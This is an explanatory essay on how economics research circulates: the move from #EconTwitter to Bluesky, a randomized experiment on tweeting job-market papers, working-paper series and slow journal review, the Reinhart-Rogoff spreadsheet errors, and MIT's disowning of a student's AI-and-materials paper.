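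Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Economists had used the label #EconTwitter for their discussions there. The American Economic Association's *Report on the Status of Social Media Use in Economics* describes #EconTwitter as a former centre of positive interaction that "has declined". Many academics moved to Bluesky, a similar service. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) followed about 300,000 academics and found that 18% had moved by early 2025. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025) links a wave of departures to the US election of November 2024, in which Musk was one of Trump's closest supporters.

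In March 2025, for the first time, more posts on Bluesky than on X linked to that year's research, according to Times Higher Education's *X’s dominance ‘over’ as Bluesky becomes new hub for research*. X still had far more research posts in total. By August, a study reported in Times Higher Education's *X’s Altmetric hegemony ‘ending’, with Bluesky ‘clear alternative’* (2025) had found that Bluesky matched X's engagement with research. These figures cover academics in general, and economists may have moved sooner or later.

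Some blogs never stopped publishing, including Marginal Revolution, Econbrowser and the market-design blog of Alvin Roth, a Nobel laureate at Stanford. In his post *Social media, job market outcomes, and ethics of field experiments* (2026), Roth announced a Twitter experiment.

### Promoting papers at random

Economists finishing a doctorate send employers a job-market paper. Employers interview some applicants and invite a few for a campus visit, known as a flyout, before making offers. In *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a recommendation on Twitter helps by choosing at random which job-market papers to promote. The bloggers had refused to do roughly the same for McKenzie and Özler.

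The researchers invited more than 2,700 candidates in the 2022–23 job market, and nearly 600 agreed. Each candidate wrote a tweet of up to 280 characters about their paper, which the researchers posted from an account created for the purpose. They then asked economists with at least 4,500 followers to quote some of the tweets by candidates in their own field. They suggested neutral wording, for example that the economist was retweeting to help publicise candidates in the field.

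To assign the promotion in *Social Media Exposure and Job Outcomes*, Chen, Cohn and colleagues (2023) first separated candidates from under-represented groups (women, ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ people) from the rest. Within each category, they ranked candidates by how often other researchers had cited their main adviser, then divided the ranked list into consecutive sets of three. Two candidates in each set received the promotion in the under-represented category, compared with one in the other category. The trial's registration (Chen 2022) lists 247 candidates with the promotion and 278 without. Because the odds of receiving it differed between the categories, comparing these two totals directly would be misleading, so the analysis accounts for both the category and the set of three.

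| Outcome | Without promotion | Effect of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the tweet | | +441% |
| Likes | | +303% |
| Interviews | | No significant effect |
| Flyouts | 5.4 | +1 |
| Job offers, women only | 3 | +0.9 |

The finding on interviews comes from the University of Michigan's *Can a tweet become a job offer* (2026). Qiu and colleagues calculate that the extra flyout from one retweet is about as much as candidates gain from having a paper published or under revision at a journal, and half the advantage of a degree from a top-30 institution. The blog post *Academic economists are overcommitted* (2024) gives a shortage of time as the explanation. A committee with 500 to 1,000 applicants can't read all their papers, so its members may skim one because a famous economist shared it.

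If that explanation were right, one would expect more interviews as well, since committees eliminate the most candidates when choosing whom to interview. The lack of an effect on interviews could mean that the tweets mattered only when committees looked more carefully at a shortlist, or that chance inflated the result for flyouts. The candidates reported their own outcomes in a survey, and the researchers compared interviews, flyouts and offers across several groups, which makes a chance result more likely. Chen had registered the trial and its main outcomes before the first tweet, but the detailed analysis plan dates from May 2023, long after the tweets had ended and after the survey had begun. The plan focused on under-represented groups as a whole, but among those groups only women received extra offers.

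The working paper came out in May 2024 and started an argument about ethics. Critics objected that if the number of jobs is fixed, promoting some candidates harms others. The researchers had also told participants that they would post the tweets, but not that some would be quoted. In a section added to the published version, Qiu and colleagues respond that the number of filled jobs isn't fixed, because departments often interview the wrong people and end the season with vacancies. That means one candidate's gain doesn't have to be another's loss, but some candidates in the control group may still have lost offers.

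### What the move changed

Economists can announce a paper's result in a tweet, but they have little room to explain the reasoning behind it. Sumner needed many long blog posts to explain why low interest rates might be a sign of tight money, and readers could follow the objections in the comments. Economists can string tweets into a thread, but people often quote a single tweet without the rest. Those who want to write at length can again do so in newsletters.

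The spread of papers was also easier to trace on blogs, because bloggers customarily credited the blog where they had found a paper. McKenzie and Özler could see, for example, that Freakonomics had picked up one of its papers from Marginal Revolution. On X, discussion of research has become harder for outsiders to track since Musk took over, according to *Are there stars in Bluesky*. Repeating the 2011 study would therefore be harder today, even though far more economists have posted on Twitter than ever kept a blog.

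The effect on who gets heard is mixed. The American Economic Association considers social media particularly helpful to people who might count as outsiders, and the experiment's result for women supports this. Yet promotion helped candidates from top institutions more than it helped others, and a retweet from a highly cited economist helped more than one from an economist with many followers. Peter Rousseau, the association's secretary, suggests in *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)* (2026) that if every candidate received such promotion, those from outside the top departments might gain most. The strongest candidates can accept only one offer each, and the jobs they turn down would go to candidates employers might otherwise have overlooked. The experiment could not test this because it promoted fewer than half of the participants and no one else in the market.

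Economists who posted on Twitter under their own names also attracted abuse on the anonymous forum EJMR. By 2022 almost 8,000 EJMR topics opened with a link to Twitter, and *Anonymous Attention and Abuse* found high levels of misogyny in those about prominent women economists. Because this abuse was on EJMR, it doesn't prove that economists were ruder on Twitter than they had been on blogs. But an economist can't delete insults about her tweets from EJMR the way she can delete comments on her own blog.

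## Economics working papers and slow journals

The job-market papers that candidates promoted on Twitter were unpublished drafts, and many economics papers remain unpublished for years. Economists circulate a result as a working paper within weeks of finishing it, and a journal certifies it later. At the leading journals, this takes more than two years from submission on average. In the meantime, officials may be using the working paper to argue for a policy.

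### Getting into a series

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs the best-known series of economics working papers. At least one author of each paper must be an NBER affiliate, and NBER chooses its affiliates, mostly from North American universities. According to its *Working Papers* page, NBER issues more than 1,200 papers a year, all circulated before peer review. Authors may analyse the effects of a policy but may not recommend one. NBER's board of directors approves its official publications but does not review working papers, which NBER issues "to encourage discussion and suggestions for revision before publication".

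NBER (2020) also requires authors to disclose relevant financial relationships from the past three years, including those of a spouse or partner, and suggests $10,000 a year as a reasonable threshold. The rule covers co-authors from outside the network too. Readers can therefore see who paid the authors, but NBER does not require its staff to check the regressions.

The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a mainly European network, and IZA, a network of labour economists founded in Bonn, also issue papers by their members and their members' co-authors. IZA's series has since moved to LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg. Anyone can upload papers to SSRN, a website owned by the publisher Elsevier. Its staff check that an upload looks like scholarly work, but not whether it is correct.

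An economist outside the networks can therefore still post a paper, on SSRN or in a university's own series, but has more trouble getting people to read it. One sign of this is the prominence scale in *Research candidates for evaluation*, published by The Unjournal, a non-profit organisation that commissions public evaluations of working papers. The scale puts an NBER working paper in the top band from the day it comes out, before any referee has seen it, alongside an article in one of the five leading journals. Some of this attention is deserved, since NBER appoints people with strong records. But a good paper by someone without an affiliation starts at a disadvantage, and the easiest way to remove that disadvantage is to find an affiliated co-author.

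Affiliates also compete with one another for readers. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) cites evidence that even the most visible series now release so many papers that they crowd each other out. Economists find it hard to keep up with the work that experts they trust consider important, which is one reason a blog link could raise a paper's downloads as much as McKenzie and Özler found.

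### How the wait grew

Around 1970, a leading economics journal typically accepted a paper six to nine months after submission. By the end of the 1990s, acceptance took 20 to 30 months. In *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (2002), the MIT economist Glenn Ellison attributed a substantial part of the slowdown to journals asking for more extensive revisions. To explain why they asked for more, he considered whether papers had become more complex, whether the profession had outgrown its journals and whether editors had become less inclined to favour people they knew. He found evidence for some of these explanations, but together they left most of the slowdown unexplained, and he suggested that social norms might have shifted.

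Referees learn how much to demand partly from the reports they receive on their own papers. If each asks for slightly more than they were asked for, the demands keep growing, and papers can end up taking two years even though no editor decided they should.

Economists usually study delay at the "top five" journals: the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Review of Economic Studies*, the *American Economic Review* (AER), the *Journal of Political Economy* and *Econometrica*. Card and DellaVigna (2013), in *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics*, counted everything these journals had published since 1970. Submissions doubled from about 2,800 in 1990 to 5,800 in 2011. Yet the journals published fewer articles, down from about 400 a year in the late 1970s to about 300 in 2011–12. To estimate the acceptance rate, Card and DellaVigna divided each year's articles by the average number of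 submissions in the two preceding years:

| Journal | Earlier acceptance rate | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 13.8% (1976–80) | 8.1% |
| *Econometrica* | 27.1% (1976–80) | 8.5% |
| *Journal of Political Economy* | 13.3% (1976–80) | 4.8% |
| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 10.9% (early 1970s) | 3.5% |
| *Review of Economic Studies* | 16.9% (early 1980s) | 5.5% |

Card and DellaVigna suspect that longer papers explain much of the fall in the number of articles. Measured in a standard format, the average article grew from 16 pages in the early 1970s to 45.5 in 2011–12. The journals added pages, but not enough to keep up, and only the AER published more issues. A department that requires one top-five article for tenure therefore asks for more than it did in 1980. More co-authorship has partly made up for this, as the average number of authors per article rose from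 1.3 to 2.2 over the same period.

### Where the months go

Hadavand and his colleagues compared four of the top five economics journals and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* with journals in other fields. The other social science journals were one in political science and two in psychology, and the natural science journals were *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

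| Field | Mean months from submission to acceptance, 2012–13 | Same, 2020 | Slowest tenth of articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 24.7 | 26.4 | 50 months or more |
| Other social sciences | 12.8 | 14.4 | 24 months or more |
| Natural sciences | 5.8 | 7.2 | 13 months or more |

An economics paper with a typical wait in 2020 would have been among the slowest 3% at the two natural science journals. The pandemic does not explain this, because the economics journals had accepted 87% of their 2020 articles by the start of April. The longest wait in the data was seven years and five months.

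These figures also leave out any time a paper spent at journals that rejected it, because they start from its submission to the journal that eventually accepted it. Journals below the top five decide faster, but many of their articles were first rejected by higher-ranked journals.

Low acceptance rates don't fully explain the delay either. The top five economics journals accept about 6% of submissions and *Nature* about 8%, yet *Nature* and PNAS are far quicker. Papers in *Nature* and PNAS are shorter, so political science and psychology are more useful comparisons. Acceptance in those fields still takes half as long as in economics.

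Three of the top five economics journals gave Hadavand and colleagues confidential records of 241 articles published in 2012 and 2013, with the date of every decision and resubmission. Articles took an average of 22 months to be accepted, of which they spent 12 with their authors and ten with the journal. Articles with a typical total wait spent about ten months with each. The slowest tenth spent 18 months with the journal and 26 with their authors. A quarter of authors took more than a year over their first revision.

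Hadavand and his colleagues therefore mostly blame authors for the longest waits. They overstate this by claiming that authors account for over half of the variation in waiting times at each journal. In their own breakdown, the authors' share is 86% at one journal and 59% at another, but only 26% at the third, where differences in the journal's handling time mattered more. The first journal strictly enforces a three-month limit on referees, so its handling time hardly varies and almost all the variation comes from authors. Editors could evidently reduce some of the delay at the other two.

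### Two papers and their dates

Ellison's next paper on the subject, *Is Peer Review in Decline?* (2007), went through the same process. It is about whether well-known economists still need journals, and it first appeared as an NBER working paper in July 2007. Lorcan Dempsey quoted its conclusions on his blog that month, in *QOTD* (2007), and the Scholarly Kitchen's *the end of peer review* (2008) discussed it at length.

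By July 2009 Ellison had a revised version in which he thanked several anonymous referees, and two editors who had handled the paper "with remarkable efficiency". *Economic Inquiry* printed the paper in July 2011, when its newest publication counts were eight years old. Langlois (2011) reproduced the printed abstract that month in *The Decline of Peer Review*. It differs from the 2009 abstract by one comma and three hyphens, though the body of the paper may have changed more.

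The study of slow publishing by Hadavand and his colleagues makes a useful comparison:

| Stage | Ellison | Hadavand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First working paper | July 2007 | August 2021 |
| Evidence of review | Thanks referees by July 2009 | Accepted by June 2022 |
| Print | July 2011 | First issue of 2024 |
| Working paper to print | 4 years | About 2½ years |

The second paper was published quickly by the standards it describes, and most of its wait came after acceptance. Hadavand and his colleagues consider the delay after acceptance unimportant now, because journals put accepted articles online and authors can list them on their CVs at once. Their analysis of *Economic Inquiry* is older, though. It came out as a separate working paper in 2020, and they shortened it to a single section of this paper.

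The working paper by Hadavand and colleagues has three recorded citations in RePEc, including any made after a journal accepted it. RePEc misses many citations and may count the IZA version separately, but there is little sign that the working paper had spread the result before acceptance. By contrast, Ellison's working paper had readers and critics years before it appeared in a journal.

The abstract of *Publishing Economics* changed between the IZA version and the journal. In the IZA version, Hadavand and colleagues wrote that they "demonstrate" that authors cause much of the lag, and that another round of revision "is productive of" further citations. In the published abstract, they wrote only that extra rounds "are related to" more citations. This wording is better, because nobody assigned the extra rounds at random. They also added a proposal that authors should be able to pass on referees'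 reports from a journal that had rejected the paper. As with McKenzie and Özler's softened claims about blogs, it isn't clear whether a referee or a seminar audience prompted the changes.

### Economists who can skip the journals

Ellison asked in 2007 whether the internet had made second-tier journals optional for economists who were already famous. Economists once needed a journal to reach readers. Now a Harvard professor can post a paper online and expect people to read it, while an unknown author still needs a journal's name to attract readers.

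*Is Peer Review in Decline?* (Ellison 2009) compares publications in 1990–93 and 2000–03, dividing credit for joint papers among their authors. Between the two periods, the five highest-ranked economics departments' share of papers in 13 leading field journals, which each cover one branch of economics, fell from 4.0% to 2.7%. By the second period, members of these departments were each publishing less than one such paper per decade. The departments as a group did not withdraw from the top five journals, but Harvard's count there fell from 49 papers to 32. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which is edited at Harvard, published about 15 Harvard papers in each period, so Harvard's output in the other four journals halved.

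Ellison examined the CVs of Harvard economists who had won tenure there before the age of 40, six in 1993 and five in 2003. The later group published more in total, but much of it was in conference volumes and other outlets without ordinary peer review. The average number of such publications per person over a four-year period rose from 1.1 to 7.5. In groups this small, one or two prolific people can change the average a lot, and one of the five had 41 publications.

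Citations give Ellison more support. In 21 economics journals, citations per Harvard economist rose from 18.9 in 1994 to 31.2 in 2004, while they fell slightly in the next four departments. Harvard's unpublished papers were cited often, and publishing in a top journal seemed to add few citations for economists in several leading departments. However, the rise at Harvard came almost entirely from older work. Citations to recent papers stayed at about seven per person, though in the next four departments they fell from 7.1 to 5.3.

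Other explanations fit some of the same facts. Stronger competition from other universities could have crowded out the top departments, and Langlois suggested that a change in how productivity is spread among departments might explain the trend. Economists might also have given up on minor papers because revising the major ones took so long. Ellison tested this last explanation by looking at the most productive authors everywhere, who should have suffered most from the slowdown, and found that they had not cut back on field journals. Among authors with similar records, those at top universities published less in these journals, which suggests that the department's name let people skip them. But this pattern disappeared when he included authors with only one recent article in a top journal. He concluded that the decline of peer review was probably the most important factor and the slowdown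 a secondary one, but conceded that no single theory fitted all the facts.

His larger worry was that the process might reinforce itself. The Scholarly Kitchen quotes his argument that if top economists withdraw from a journal, publishing there becomes a weaker signal, which gives others a reason to withdraw. Later figures show no general withdrawal. Submissions to the top five journals kept rising after 2007, and the wait for a decision did not get shorter, though one would expect it to if authors were leaving. Most economists had come to depend more on the journals, but total submissions can't show whether the most famous ones withdrew, since a few hundred missing papers would barely change a total of 5,800.

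### The case for slow review

Defenders of the system argue that revision makes papers better, and there is some evidence, though not strong, that an extra round helps. Among the 241 top-five articles, 27% went through two rounds of submission, 51% through three and 22% through four. Papers with three or four rounds received somewhat more citations per year than papers with two, but the difference is not statistically significant after controlling for differences between the journals. For the median article, rather than the average, the gain is smaller but statistically significant.

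The case for spending a long time on each round is weaker. With the number of rounds held fixed, papers that spend an extra ten months with their authors receive about 1.4 fewer citations a year, compared with an average of about eight. This association appears in empirical and experimental papers but not in pure theory. Extra time with referees and editors makes no difference to citations.

Hadavand and colleagues acknowledge that weak papers may have needed more rounds, but they find it hard to believe that weak papers also explain the slow revisions, because the time authors spend on a revision has little to do with how long the journal took to first respond. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since an editor can take a month to write a letter that asks for a year's work, and the papers that receive such letters may be the ones with the most serious problems. The data show that slowly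 revised papers are not more influential, but not how the same papers would have turned out if their authors had hurried.

The other defence is that employers need a signal. An assistant professor in the United States usually has about six years to earn tenure, and the colleagues who vote on it cannot all judge work outside their own fields, so they use the journal's decision instead. Hadavand and his colleagues point out that journalists also often ask whether a study has been peer-reviewed, as do lawyers who call economists as expert witnesses. A working paper cannot provide this signal, however many people have read it.

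Some evidence also suggests that journals help less established authors. In a later study of editors' decisions, Card and DellaVigna found that referees and editors discount the citations that prolific authors can expect. Specialists whom they asked to compare matched pairs of papers gave no sign of thinking that prolific authors get more citations than they deserve, so Card and DellaVigna infer that referees and editors deliberately support authors with shorter records. This makes the second tier somewhat fairer than the first, where NBER's choice of affiliates decides who starts with an audience.

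### The case against the top five

The signal justifies the wait only if it is accurate. James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan questioned its accuracy in 2020 in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics: The Tyranny of the Top Five*. They followed people hired by the 35 leading US economics departments and estimated that those with three top-five articles received tenure at a rate 370% higher than those with none but otherwise similar publication records. Articles in other journals counted for far less. Yet much influential research appears outside the top five, and many top-five articles attract little attention. Heckman and Moktan concluded that departments were using an unreliable test, and that it pushed young economists towards work that the editors of those five journals would like.

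Part of their tenure result could reflect talent, since people who publish in the best journals may be better economists in ways that a list of publications doesn't capture. This objection matters less for their second point, because if good papers often appear elsewhere, a committee that looks only at the top five journals will miss some good candidates whatever the reason for the tenure gap.

Authors tolerate a lot from these journals. A column on VoxEU, CEPR's policy website, describes what happened when the AER and the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, a respected journal just below the top five, both limited the length of submissions. The European journal lost longer papers, which had been more likely to get a favourable first decision. Authors who wanted to publish in the AER still submitted, after trimming their papers by about 5%, and the papers it finally accepted were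 hardly any shorter. The column concludes that a top-five journal has "substantial monopoly power over submissions". A journal with that power can be slow with little risk of losing submissions.

The delays mainly hurt people without tenure. Suppose an assistant professor submits her best paper at the start of her second year. One top-five journal rejects it after six months, and another accepts it after 26 months, the average in 2020. She has waited 32 months, almost half of the six years before her tenure decision, and is well into her fourth year. If the second journal had rejected the paper after two rounds of review, she might have had time for only one more attempt. University administrators may then compare her record with that of a psychologist whose journals decide in half the time.

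### Faster journals

Some editors have tried to shorten the wait while keeping the signal that publication gives. In 2007 *Economic Inquiry* began to let authors choose a fast track, on which the editors would accept or reject a paper as it stood, instead of the regular track, on which referees could ask for revisions. The editors accepted about 16% of fast-track papers and 15% of the others. The fast track mainly helped authors avoid very long waits, since the slowest tenth of accepted papers took at least 7.5 months on it and at least 17 on the regular track.

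Authors five to ten years past their doctorate, who often have a tenure or promotion decision ahead, were over a third more likely to choose the fast track. Fast-track papers later attracted more citations than regular ones. More successful authors also tended to choose that track, and although the comparison adjusts for their earlier citations, they may still have sent their more finished work there. The comparison shows no sign that skipping the revisions did any harm.

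The American Economic Association, which publishes the AER, went further with *AER: Insights*, a journal for shorter papers. In 2020 and 2021 it took four months on average to accept a paper, and nine out of ten acceptances came within five months. Another of the association's journals lets authors submit the reports from an earlier rejection, so that new referees don't have to start again. That journal accepted papers submitted with old reports after ten months on average, compared with 15 for the rest. Authors with harsh reports presumably didn't submit them, so reusing reports probably doesn't explain the whole five-month difference.

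Hadavand and his colleagues would also give authors six months to revise a paper and replace any referee who takes more than three months. Neither rule requires new technology or money. At least two of the top five journals already pay their editors, and one of them pays $51,500 a year.

### Review between the tiers

In spring 2020, even four months was too long to wait, because governments were already choosing between lockdowns and reopening. Economists were estimating the costs faster than any journal's referees could review the work. CEPR responded with *Covid Economics*, edited by Charles Wyplosz in Geneva. Its editors accepted or rejected each submission within days, without asking for revisions. It published 83 issues between April 2020 and July 2021, sometimes several a week at first.

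The editors promised less than a journal does, checking only that a paper was competent and relevant. Authors could still submit the paper to a journal afterwards, because many leading journals had agreed not to count *Covid Economics* as prior publication. Readers got a quick opinion from an economist who had at least looked at the paper, which is more than NBER offers. But a few days is not enough to rerun an analysis, and the infection data were changing during those months. The arrangement also relied on editors willing to drop other work during an emergency, much as the experts who read Deolalikar's manuscript did.

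The Unjournal takes the opposite approach and spends more effort on fewer papers. It pays experts to evaluate research that has already appeared, and it publishes their reports but not the papers. Authors can still send the work to a journal. In its direct evaluation track, The Unjournal picks papers itself, notifies the authors and commissions evaluations whether or not they agree. It justifies this by the influence that NBER papers have on policy. These papers may wait years for peer review, and many never appear in a journal. Meanwhile, outsiders can hardly learn of a paper's weaknesses unless they attended a seminar where somebody pointed them out.

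The Unjournal's direct evaluation track began with NBER papers and later added other selective series. The Unjournal looks for new papers on urgent questions and for old papers that are widely cited but have never appeared in a journal. Under the rules in *"Direct evaluation" track*, NBER papers are generally eligible. The Unjournal considers CEPR papers case by case, because a CEPR member's co-author may be a doctoral student whose career a harsh public report could damage. Ordinary peer review protects such a student by keeping the referee's report private, but this also keeps the report from everyone who relies on the working paper.

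To choose among thousands of papers, The Unjournal has AI models score them from 0 to 100, and people then review the suggestions. By default, a paper's relevance to decisions counts for 30% of the score, how much an evaluation would add for 30%, timing for 20%, and the quality of the methods for only 10%. A prominent paper with flaws can therefore outrank a careful one that nobody uses, because readers gain more from a warning about the flawed paper. Editors at a top-five journal instead look for papers worth publishing, and the public never learns why they reject an influential one.

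## Two influential economics papers that failed outside review

Anyone can download an economics working paper, but readers usually can't see the calculations behind it. Two papers became famous before anyone outside had checked their calculations. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff linked high government debt to a collapse in economic growth, and nobody found the mistakes in their main figure for more than three years. In 2024 a doctoral student, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, credited an AI tool with a large increase in scientific discoveries. His university disowned the paper within six months but has never publicly explained what was wrong with the data.

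### The 90% threshold

Reinhart, then at the University of Maryland, and Rogoff, at Harvard, released their paper as an NBER working paper in January 2010. The *American Economic Review* printed a six-page version in May, in an issue reserved for papers from the American Economic Association's annual meeting. Those papers do not go through the journal's usual refereeing, but in a reference list they look much like refereed articles.

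Reinhart and Rogoff (2010), in *Growth in a Time of Debt*, used records from 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009. They sorted the country-years (one country in one year) into four groups by the size of the government's debt relative to GDP, and compared average growth in each group:

| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average growth, as published | Average growth, as later corrected |
|---|---|---|
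| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

"Growth in a Time of Debt," by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported "no obvious link between debt and growth" until debt reached 90% of GDP. Above that level, median growth was about one percentage point lower and mean growth almost four points lower. Reinhart and Rogoff described this as an association and did not try to explain how the debts had arisen.

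Politicians were less careful. Governments had borrowed heavily during the financial crisis and were deciding how soon to cut spending. Paul Ryan, the Republican chair of the US House budget committee, wrote in his 2013 budget plan that the study had found "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% harms growth. He cited no other evidence on the question, and the House passed the plan. George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's top economic official, also cited the paper often.

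### Eleven days with the spreadsheet

Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the averages for a course exercise. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their debt and growth data for each country online, but not a list of the series, years and methods they had used in the paper. Herndon could not get their result, and he could not tell whether he or the two famous economists had made a mistake. *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013), the critique he wrote with two of his professors, reports that the public data gave figures close to the ones he and his professors eventually considered correct.

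Herndon asked for the working spreadsheet, and Reinhart and Rogoff sent it on 4 April 2013. He and his co-authors posted their critique on 15 April.

The best-known mistake was in a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. It left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five countries alphabetically. Omitting Belgium mattered most, because it had 25 years of debt above 90%, with average growth of 2.6%. A careful reader could not have discovered this from the paper, because Reinhart and Rogoff reported 96 country-years above 90% and named Belgium as a source of recent ones, although the published average used only 71.

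They had also left out the years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Debt was above 90% in all 14 of these country-years. New Zealand's economy had grown by 7.7%, 11.9% and 10.8% in three of its four missing years and shrunk by 9.9% in the other. The only high-debt year left for New Zealand was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That figure was miscopied into the summary sheet as −7.9%.

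Finally, Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years with debt above 90% and then averaged the countries, giving each country equal weight. New Zealand's single year therefore counted as much as Britain's 19.

### How weighting moves an average

Three of the countries in the high-debt group are enough to show the effect of the weights:

| Country | Years above 90% in the published calculation | Average growth in those years |
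|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.6% |

If every year counts equally, average growth is (19 × 2.4 − 4 × 2.0 − 7.6) ÷ 24, or about 1.3%. If every country counts equally, it is (2.4 − 2.0 − 7.6) ÷ 3, or −2.4%. The choice of weighting changes the result from slow growth to a severe recession.

Restoring New Zealand's four missing years raises its average to 2.6%. The average by years then rises only to 1.8%, but the average by countries rises from −2.4% to 1.0%, because it counts each country equally, however few of its years are included.

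The same interaction appears in the full calculation. In the journal version of the critique, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated average growth above 90% for different combinations of the problems:

| Problems included | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
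| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and missing years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

Each of the three main problems lowers the average by only 0.3 points on its own, but together they lower it by 2.2, so no single division of the total is correct. One reasonable method is to add the problems one at a time in each of the six possible orders and average each problem's effect. This attributes about 1.0 point to the weighting, 0.9 to the missing years and 0.3 to the spreadsheet error. The copying mistake adds the last 0.1. By this measure, the spreadsheet error, which made the case famous, accounts for about an eighth of the gap.

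Most of the gap thus came from choices that somebody might defend, rather than from slips. Counting every year equally can also be criticized. A country's growth in one year is related to its growth in the next, so 19 years from Britain contain less information than 19 unrelated observations would. Herndon and colleagues accept this but object that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained their method. The choice of weights matters much less once the missing data are restored, because weighting countries equally then gives 1.9%, compared with 2.2% when years are weighted equally.

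The corrected figures still show slower growth at high debt, but not the sudden drop at 90% of GDP that politicians had relied on. Growth averages 3.2% when debt is between 60% and 90% of GDP, 2.4% between 90% and 120%, and 1.6% above 120%.

### Blogs, causation and an erratum

Mike Konczal of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, explained the critique on the institute's blog the day after it appeared, and newspapers around the world soon reported it. On 17 April the blog published a post by Arindrajit Dube, an economist at Amherst who had commented on the critique before its release, which tested whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt.

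Slow growth can raise the debt ratio even without new borrowing. A government that owes 85 in an economy producing 100 has a debt ratio of 85%. If output falls to 94, the ratio passes 90%. Dube therefore compared each country's debt ratio with its growth over the next three years and over the previous three. For ratios above about 30%, the debt ratio predicted later growth poorly and matched past growth much better. If high debt were causing slow growth, it should have predicted later growth well. This suggests that much of the association comes from slow growth leading to high debt, though it doesn't prove that debt is harmless.

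Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error within days. They denied choosing years to suit their conclusion and said their data still had gaps when they wrote the paper. In the *New York Times* on 25 April, they defended their weighting and stressed that in public they had always relied on the median, which extreme years affect less. But the spreadsheet error had also distorted the medians, which they recognised only after another exchange in the newspaper. They posted an erratum on 5 May. Restoring the data while keeping their weighting raised median growth in the group with debt above 90% from 1.6% to 2.5%, only 0.4 points below the group with debt between 60% and 90%.

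They also accepted that there is no clear threshold beyond which growth falls sharply, but they did not concede that their weighting was wrong. According to Herndon and colleagues, Reinhart and Rogoff also did not explain why they had kept the American data for 1946–49, when the US economy shrank in three years out of four, while leaving out three countries that were mostly growing. Reinhart and Rogoff could point to a later paper, *Debt Overhangs* (Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012), as support for a weaker claim. *Debt Overhangs* looked only at periods in which debt stayed above 90% for at least five years, and found growth more than one percentage point lower than at other times. This design prevents one bad year from standing for a country's whole record, but it doesn't answer Dube's question about causation.

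The *Cambridge Journal of Economics* received the critique on 9 October 2013 and published it online on 24 December, after review by four referees. By then Reinhart and Rogoff had corrected their figures. The journal version extends the analysis to the medians and to data going back to 1790. It also corrects the critics' own error in a table in the April version, which counted five high-debt years for New Zealand where the published calculation used one. The conclusion is narrower as well. In April Herndon and colleagues wrote that the errors should lead people to reassess austerity, but in December they argued only that governments could no longer justify it by the 90% threshold.

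### A thousand scientists and an AI tool

Toner-Rodgers was still taking the core courses of his doctorate at MIT when he wrote "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". The version dated 26 November 2024 describes an experiment on 1,018 scientists who developed new materials at an unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given them an AI tool at random, so that he could compare those with and without it. He reported that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product prototypes, and that scientists who were already good at their work gained most.

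The *Wall Street Journal* ran a photograph of Toner-Rodgers between two of the best-known economists at MIT, Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize, and David Autor. Acemoglu called the work "fantastic", and Autor said he was "floored". *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (Daniel, 2025), published on MIT's website on 10 January 2025, reported that both men had "raved" about the research. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that it was also cited in Congress. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and he stated on his website that the journal had asked him to revise and resubmit it.

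Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, was sceptical when the paper came out because it is hard to define how novel a material is. In January a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned Acemoglu and Autor about the paper. According to Futurism, he asked how the AI tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have achieved such gains. The two economists could not find satisfactory answers and reported their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February.

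MIT announced the outcome on 16 May 2025 in *Assuring an accurate research record*, declaring "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers had left the university by then. MIT understood that only an author could request a withdrawal from arXiv, and had told him to do so. When he did not, MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings, and that they were speaking out because the paper was influencing debate even without formal publication.

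### What looked wrong to a materials scientist

On the same day, a materials scientist went through the paper on a blog, in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*. Several features seemed implausible:

- Few American companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and fewer still divide them among fields as different as metal alloys and biomaterials.
- A company that had run such a large experiment on its own staff would have little reason to hand the results to one first-year student instead of publishing them.
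- Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, although experiments on a subject this complicated usually give some ambiguous ones.
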